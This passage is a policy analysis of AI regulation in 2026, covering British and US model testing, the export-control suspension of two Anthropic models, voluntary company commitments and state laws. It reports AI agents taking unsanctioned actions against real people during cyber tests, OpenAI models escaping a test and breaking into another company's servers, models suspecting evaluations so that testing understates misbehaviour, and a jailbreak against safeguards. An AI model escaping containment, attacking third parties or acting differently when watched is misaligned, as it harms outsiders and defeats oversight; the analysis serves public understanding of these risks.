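Ministers have at least used the findings. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament in September 2026, Narayan (2026) cited the institute's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A government without its own testers would have had to rely on developers for such a figure.

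### Did the lack of power help?

Developers may have cooperated with the institute because it could not punish them. Pilots were more willing to report mistakes to NASA than to the FAA for a similar reason. A company that hands over an unreleased model runs little legal risk if the testers have no say over its release. The company also benefits from the testing, since governments hold secret information about weapons and cyber-attacks that private testers cannot see. A ministerial statement of February 2025 described the institute's work as rooted in the strength of its partnerships with frontier companies (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

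It is hard to tell whether developers would have cooperated with the institute without the prospect of a law. They began giving it more access in 2024, when the new government was promising legislation. But the tests continued through the spring of 2026, after ministers had stopped talking about giving the institute legal powers. So the threat of an imminent bill was probably not the main reason for cooperation, though companies may have thought that refusing access would revive plans for legislation.

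The less favourable account is that the institute made binding law seem unnecessary, because a government that could point to the world's best-known testing team was under less pressure to do anything else. Ministers' answers in 2025 give this some support, particularly Lloyd's, who was asked about powers and described research. But ministers also said they preferred to regulate the uses of AI through existing bodies, a reason for inaction that did not depend on having an institute. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay close to the Trump administration. If so, the bill might have stalled even without the institute.

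Events since the summer of 2026 weaken the unfavourable account further. In October the government announced a package that included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). It also proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It credited voluntary cooperation with making the institute's work possible, but warned that this cooperation guaranteed neither access before release nor action when the public and company assessments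 of a model differed. It listed ten gaps in the law, including the lack of powers to demand access and to halt deployment.

The British government sought legal powers three years after founding its institute, which suggests that having an institute does not permanently satisfy the demand for regulation. The American food and drug chemists had waited 44 years. The shorter wait in Britain owes a lot to incidents reported over the summer by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself, in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. Narayan gave these incidents as one of the reasons for the September statement.

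The institute was a source of both the shock and the expertise. It had given agents internet access during a cyber test, and in a few runs they took sustained action against real people. Schwab and colleagues counted nineteen unsanctioned events across ten runs. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access and adding live monitoring. The institute took these steps on its own initiative, as it had no regulator to order them.

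The October clause fits the view that an early institution shapes later law. A government that already employed testers asked for the power to inspect and test, rather than for a ban or a set of documents. Its choice of a cyber security bill may also partly reflect the 2025 renaming, which had classed the institute's work as security. But the incidents involved agents breaking into computer systems, so a cyber bill was a natural choice anyway. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain could end up with strong powers over hacking risks but weak ones over risks not classed as security.

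Between the promise of 2024 and the clause of 2026, developers released several generations of models, and the institute had only the access those developers chose to give. By David's argument, this delay matters even if Britain eventually gets the law it could have had in 2025.

### Tests that wear out

A testing institute's methods lose value as models improve. A test can't distinguish between models if they all fail it or all pass it. The Zero Energy range went from one that every model failed to one that every model passed within a single generation of OpenAI's models. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Vaccine regulators had an easier task in this respect. Margaret Pittman's 1944 test of the strength of whooping cough vaccine remained useful for decades because the disease did not change in a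 way that made the test easier to pass.

A more serious problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of cases. Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.4 per cent of cases. Considering the possibility of a test doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it does make good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

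Testers can partly compensate by monitoring a model's actions and the reasoning text it writes before acting, but this method is also becoming less effective. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible in the institute's tests of unreleased models. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

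Statutory access would stop a developer from refusing a test, but it would not make the test informative if the model can recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to such a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and training records is not enough.

Because tests become obsolete as models improve, the argument for building evaluation capacity early is also less straightforward. A country that starts late loses less than it might seem, since many of the tests it missed would be obsolete by now. The lasting benefits of starting early are staff who are skilled at writing new tests and a record of how earlier models scored. A law that named particular tests or pass marks would become outdated as models outgrew them, so early testers would be more useful to legislators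 if the law let them keep changing the tests.

### Assessors whom developers invite

Developers have also invited private organisations to test their models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, were running pre-release tests well before 2026. Schwab and colleagues note that such evaluators said their access was inconsistent and that they had days rather than weeks to run tests.

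In October 2026 Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR, under which six METR staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

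These arrangements give outsiders a view of a developer's internal work that few government testers have had. Anthropic compared its METR visitors to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. But a bank cannot end an examiner's visit, and the examiner's agency can penalise the bank. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own terms with the assessors and could presumably decline to renew them. An assessor that wants to return has some reason to be tactful, as does a public institute that depends on developers' goodwill. Having several assessors at several companies reduces this pressure, because one company's refusal would stand out if its rivals kept letting assessors in.

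Accreditation would make assessors less dependent on the companies they examine. A public body would certify that assessors were competent and independent, and could withdraw certification from lax ones. Singapore has proposed eventually moving towards accreditation. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, an idea that Schwab and colleagues trace to financial and standards regulation.

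Assessments also need funding, and developers that choose and pay their own assessors have a reason to choose lenient ones. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The government would judge the private regulators by their results, so it would need enough expertise to tell good results from bad. Public money avoids the conflict of interest more directly. The EU's AI Office, for example, has contracted METR to help it assess the risk of humans losing control of AI. Charging companies fees can also avoid the conflict if they don't choose who assesses them. Drug companies, for example, help pay for the FDA's reviewers but cannot choose them.

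Accrediting auditors and licensing private regulators both require officials who understand testing well enough to judge the people who do it. Britain could ask its institute to make those judgments. Kenya and Nigeria have no evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' data, so regulators there would have to accredit auditors despite having little testing experience themselves.

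## What happened when the US government could test models but had no licensing law?

The American testing centre had no more legal power over a model's release than Britain's institute had. But in June 2026 the US government used an export law to force a developer to withdraw two new models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order stating that nothing in it authorised the licensing of AI models.

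### The order of 2 June

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), let the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and cyber-defence agency, decide which AI models were "covered frontier models". The NSA would base this decision on classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials would help choose these partners.

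The 30-day limit seems to have been a compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that parts of the order resembled the Biden order that Trump repealed in January 2025. So the government returned to some of the same work within seventeen months, this time without requiring developers to report anything.

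The statement about licensing meant only that officials could not cite the order's section on frontier models as authority to require a permit. Another clause preserved every power that departments already had under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive work. The American government and the British institute both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying the US government had approved the release.

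On the evening of 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

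On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether. His statement, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Fable returned on 1 July.

### How an export rule became a release permit

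American export rules cover information as well as goods. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

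A chip maker that receives one of these letters can keep selling to Americans, but an AI developer with hundreds of millions of users online cannot easily do the same, because it doesn't know which of them are foreign. A letter restricting foreign access therefore forces the developer to cut off everyone's access to the model until the government grants a licence or withdraws the letter.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. But when a model runs on its developer's servers, those servers are a chokepoint, and Anthropic turned off both models within hours. This objection applies better to open models, because anyone can download their weights and nobody can recall the copies.

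The legal basis for any of this is far from clear. The rules define a deemed export as a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting somebody use a model is probably not a release. The user receives answers but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The bureau itself stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

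The government could reply that foreign companies copy models through distillation, asking them huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work backwards from the version of a program that a computer runs to its source code. The rules still exclude the running version from deemed exports, so the possibility of slow and difficult copying has not counted as a release before.

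Rozenshtein also suggests that individual answers from a model could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build, say, software for cyber-attacks. This theory would avoid the argument about access. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not single out any dangerous answers. It also restricted citizens of every country, although the rule it relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia.

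### Why did the government act?

Officials gave more than one reason. In the letter, according to Reuters, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said, in Rozenshtein's summary, that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw Fable, and the company refused.

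The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable deprived attackers of very little. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

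Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether the bureau had done the evaluation itself, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre. Anthropic states that the centre's researchers tested Fable's original and revised safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since officials may refuse to accept a small risk from a very capable model. But the account of the centre's favourable view comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in reporting it.

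The outcome of the dispute fits the jailbreak explanation better than the one about foreign intelligence. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and it stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Lutnick had used a rule about who could receive a technology, but it led to a change in how the product worked for everyone, including Americans.

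Critics saw a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. After the June letter, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

### Rules that only some companies have read

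The voluntary framework in Trump's order was ready by August. A White House official told reporters that the White House had met the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff then reviewed the framework with industry representatives on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement. The White House decided to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

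Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art". Because it leaves out open models, an open model with the same hacking abilities as Fable would escape review, even though its developer could never withdraw it after release.

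In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". One of its arguments concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed reports on the incident within weeks, but nobody outside the government's process could tell whether the government's own reviews looked for the same fault. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked for the text to be published.

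The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government agreed in September to a narrower request but then declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The government's index of these records, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government invoked three exemptions for it, including the one for classified information. In August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified, telling Axios that being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone.

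Secrecy also gives some companies a reason to defend the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the framework favours the large developers that have read the rules. A newcomer has to guess which models the government wants to see and how it picks trusted partners. If the large developers come to value that advantage, they may resist a published law that would remove it. This would be policy feedback similar to a licence holder's interest in keeping rivals out.

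### When is a voluntary review a licence?

From 12 to 30 June Anthropic needed a licence in the ordinary sense, because it could not lawfully serve foreign users without the government's permission. The August framework is harder to classify. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Neither description is accurate if developers really are free to decline.

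When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler testified that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's procedure. The June letter therefore gave the voluntary review a penalty that the order had not included.

How strongly that penalty deters a developer depends on what the developer expects. Most would probably choose the review, because it can run alongside other preparations for a launch, while a suspension cuts off paying customers with no set end date. If only the length of the delay mattered, a developer might do better to skip the review even if a letter was certain to follow, since the order allows the government up to 30 days with a model and the June suspension lasted only 18.

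OpenAI's conduct suggests the same thing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Protect Democracy alleges that the company negotiated a private agreement to do so in late June, when Anthropic's models were still under export controls. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded access to future models. But it had already been sharing models with government testers for nearly two years, so the letter cannot fully explain that promise.

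### Did the missing law cause the improvised one?

Officials who can measure a danger but have no statute to address it may use any power they have, even if Congress designed it for something else. Streeck and Thelen call this conversion, though here it applies to a law rather than an institution. The developer then loses protections that a law written for the purpose would probably include.

Several of those protections were missing in June. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Kessler said the letter, unlike a licence application, did not need review by other departments. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked what evidence Lutnick had relied on, what would get the controls lifted and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce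 Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A licensing law would normally settle these points in advance. The 1938 drug law, for example, listed the grounds on which officials could refuse an application. Anthropic negotiated for about two and a half weeks to get its models back, with no published test to meet.

A licensing law would mainly have created a record of the government's decision. If the government did approve Fable before its release, it apparently did so informally, and three days later Lutnick could act as though the approval had never happened. Under a licensing law, he would have had to suspend or revoke a permit that his own government had issued, and explain why. The law would not necessarily have given Anthropic more time, since such laws often allow emergency suspensions.

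The June events are better evidence for the effect of having no licensing law than for the claim that testing first leads to improvised controls. Amazon's researchers, not the government's, found the jailbreak, and Lutnick could have sent the same letter if the testing centre had never existed. The centre may even have shortened the suspension, because it gave the government a way to check Anthropic's new safeguards.

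Hostility towards Anthropic is a serious alternative explanation. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a purely technical concern. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that hostility doesn't explain everything, since OpenAI had not quarrelled with the Pentagon as Anthropic had. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with penalties. Political relations may explain why officials treated the two companies so differently, and the lack of a statute explains why they were free to do so.

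The other possible explanation is that the government would have used export controls whatever it had built first. This has some support, because the bureau already had the power to send such letters and the Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the list of controlled exports. A licensing law would not have repealed these powers, and a president worried about Chinese spies might have used them anyway. But the government's practical demand in June was for better safeguards, and the obvious body to make that demand would have been a licensing authority that could suspend a permit, as the vaccine regulators of 1903 could do to manufacturers. A licensing law would probably have made the export letter unnecessary in this case, but not if the only concern had been who was using the model.

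### What would make it a precedent?

One letter, withdrawn after 18 days, does not amount to lock-in. In evidence for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, relayed a warning that White House discretion could become the permanent way of governing frontier AI (Hendrix (2026), in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix*). The government's later conduct could show whether that is happening.

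A second "is informed" letter would be strong evidence that the framework is compulsory in practice, especially if it went to a company on good terms with the administration, because hostility could not explain it. If a developer declined the review, released a powerful closed model and suffered no consequences, that would show that the framework was voluntary. If every developer takes part, it will be difficult to tell whether they are cooperating willingly or out of fear, and the secrecy of the terms makes this harder.

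The courts could also weaken the threat. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed on 23 June argue that using a model over the internet is not an export. If judges agreed, Kessler's tools would cover much less, and developers would risk less by refusing a review. If Congress instead extended export law to remote access, the power Lutnick improvised would have a firmer legal basis.

New legislation may also continue the arrangement without any more letters. Senator Mark Warner has proposed compulsory review by the NSA, backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The bill would keep the agency that Trump's order chose to judge models' hacking abilities, even though a compulsory system might also need to cover biological weapons or loss of human control. If a law also kept the 30-day limit or the exemption for open models, that would be further evidence that the existing arrangement had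 influenced it, particularly if its drafters gave no independent reason for those choices.

The 2026 framework's hardest test will be a change of president, since a successor could drop it as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirement. The improvised system would have outlasted its creators if a president who had campaigned against it kept both the reviews and the threat of export controls behind them.

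## Have voluntary commitments led to binding law?

The White House had reached a voluntary agreement with AI developers before the reviews that President Trump arranged in 2026. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which are public promises that no law compels a company to make or keep. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Congress has still not passed any, but three states have turned one kind of promise, to publish a plan for managing severe risks, into a legal duty.

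### What the companies promised, and what they did

Under the White House commitments, companies promised to have staff and outside testers check their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward people who reported flaws. The other four promises were to mark AI-generated content, report what models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

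In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several continents made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework stating which risks from a model it would consider intolerable and how it would keep the risks below that level. If it could not do so, it would not develop or release the model. Anthropic had published such a framework in September 2023 and OpenAI had followed that December, so the Seoul commitments spread a practice that some developers had already begun.

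*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of compliance, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

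The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some scores are also too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated content partly because those that made no audio or image models got the points automatically.

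The study also can't show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and the wording was often too vague to check. For example, a company promised to "advance privacy" without any definition of what would count.

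### How a promise became a duty in California

California's legislature first tried to enact requirements stronger than the companies' voluntary commitments. A 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it targeted models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses. The same day, the Governor of California (2024) announced that experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on evidence about what frontier models could do.

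Those experts reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, to carry out their recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors.

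| Subject | Company promises, 2023–24 | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one, with thresholds for intolerable risk | Write and follow one, and publish a redacted copy | Write, follow and publish one, with thresholds the company chooses |
| A model that remains too dangerous | Do not develop or release it | Release banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
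| Outside checks | Let outsiders test models | Annual independent audit | Describe how the company uses outside assessors |
| Ability to shut a model down | No promise | Required | Not required |
| Consequence of a breach | Bad publicity | Civil penalties | Civil penalty of up to $1 million |

SB 53 left out the promise not to release a model that was too dangerous, though a company may still include it in its framework. Outside testing also became optional, since a company need only describe its approach. But the state's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about following it. SB 53 also added protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report certain incidents to the state, and confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally.

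Wiener narrowed SB 53 in the legislature to address opponents' concerns. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. It also let the attorney general update its definition of covered developers. The final bill instead has a state department recommend updates, which the legislature would have to pass.

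A company can also rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. So SB 53 requires a company to keep its current promises but lets it replace them with weaker ones. The law could even encourage weaker promises, because a detailed framework gives the attorney general more to enforce than a vague one. Before SB 53, breaking an ambitious promise would mainly have hurt a company's reputation.

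### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's passed SB 53. The bill would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after SB 53 had become law, and by then she had agreed with legislators to replace much of the text with language based on California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. However, the final law created an office to oversee developers and gave them only 72 hours to report an incident.

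The order in which the governors signed the bills plausibly affected the content of New York's law. If Hochul had signed the June version at once, the country's only frontier AI law would have been strict, and SB 53's opponents could not have offered their preferred version as the national model. But she might have demanded cuts in June too, since Newsom had already vetoed a similar ban and developers were lobbying against this one.

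Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, concludes that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, defends the modest approach, arguing that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

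### Did the promises cause the laws?

The companies' frameworks clearly influenced the content of the state laws. SB 53 requires developers to explain their thresholds, precautions and use of outsiders, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do. Legislators did not have to invent a new kind of document, and companies that already published one could hardly argue that it was impossible to produce. Anthropic supported SB 53. A company with a framework also stood to gain from a law that imposed the same work on rivals, as careful airlines had gained from federal licences in 1926.

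It is less clear whether the promises caused legislators to act. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so he could have drawn only on the earlier company frameworks and the White House commitments. Concern about catastrophic risk may have produced both the promises and the bills. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable models. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice commit to writing a safety framework to meet those duties, though developers may comply by other means. So legislation can also lead companies to commit to frameworks, although the code's drafters could look at frameworks that companies already had.

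Critics argue the opposite, that voluntary commitments delay laws by making them seem unnecessary. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups argued that voluntary agreements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for standards that the government would set and enforce. Congress has not passed such standards in the more than three years since the first commitments.

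But Congress has failed to pass many other technology laws, including ones on subjects where companies promised very little. California's legislature passed SB 1047 just thirteen months after the White House commitments, so the promises did not persuade it to wait. The evidence that promises weakened the laws is better than the evidence that they delayed them. Once company frameworks existed, a governor who disliked a strict bill could ask for a law based on them instead, and both Newsom and Hochul eventually signed such a law.

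Events in California in late 2026 suggest that the weaker version may not last. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would require independent testing during training as well as before release. They would also let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and would let it cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

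If these recommendations become law in 2027, California will have gone from requiring disclosure to requiring tests in about two years. American drug regulation took 32 years to make the same step, from the labeling law of 1906 to the safety check introduced in 1938. Passing SB 53 evidently didn't end the political opportunity for further AI legislation in California, though that may be due more to the summer's incidents with AI agents than to anything in SB 53.

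The details of how the state carries out SB 53 could be harder to change. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect early decisions, such as which companies the law covers and how detailed a framework must be, to shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, which would reduce the danger of committing early to a bad policy.

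### Promises that companies take back

In its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with the models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, reasoning that if one developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on, the world could end up less safe. It kept a framework, but separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised regular public reports on risk.

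SB 53, in force since January, did not stop Anthropic from making this change. It required the company to publish the new version and explain the change, which Anthropic would probably have done anyway. SB 1047 would not have forced Anthropic to keep its promise either, but its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would have applied regardless of the company's policy.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision, and that the signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. In the statement, they accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Anthropic's argument about rivals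 only partly answers this, because a leading company also influences how fast its rivals develop AI.

Twelve days later, Anthropic delayed its next model, though no commitment required it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off the main training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This estimate supports Anthropic's claim that one company can't slow the field much by itself, and it is a reason to want a rule that binds every company.

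On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. If every leading developer accepted the limits, none would fall behind the others by stopping. This would address the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its own pledge.

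The proposal depends on finding a good measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so lower scores are better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it much better at a task without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

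An agreement on limits would still be voluntary, and a developer that fell behind would have the most to gain from leaving it. The nuclear industry's inspection body kept its members partly because plant owners needed its approval to get insurance on good terms. Nothing similar yet ties AI developers to a shared limit. California's proposed power to cap AI self-improvement could bind companies that operate there, if the state can decide what to measure.

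### How state laws shape the bills in Congress

The three state laws have given Congress a text to copy and a reason to act. Developers that face different rules in several states often want pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Members of Congress who want binding federal rules can therefore offer pre-emption in return for industry support. The states would have a much weaker bargaining position if they had passed no laws.

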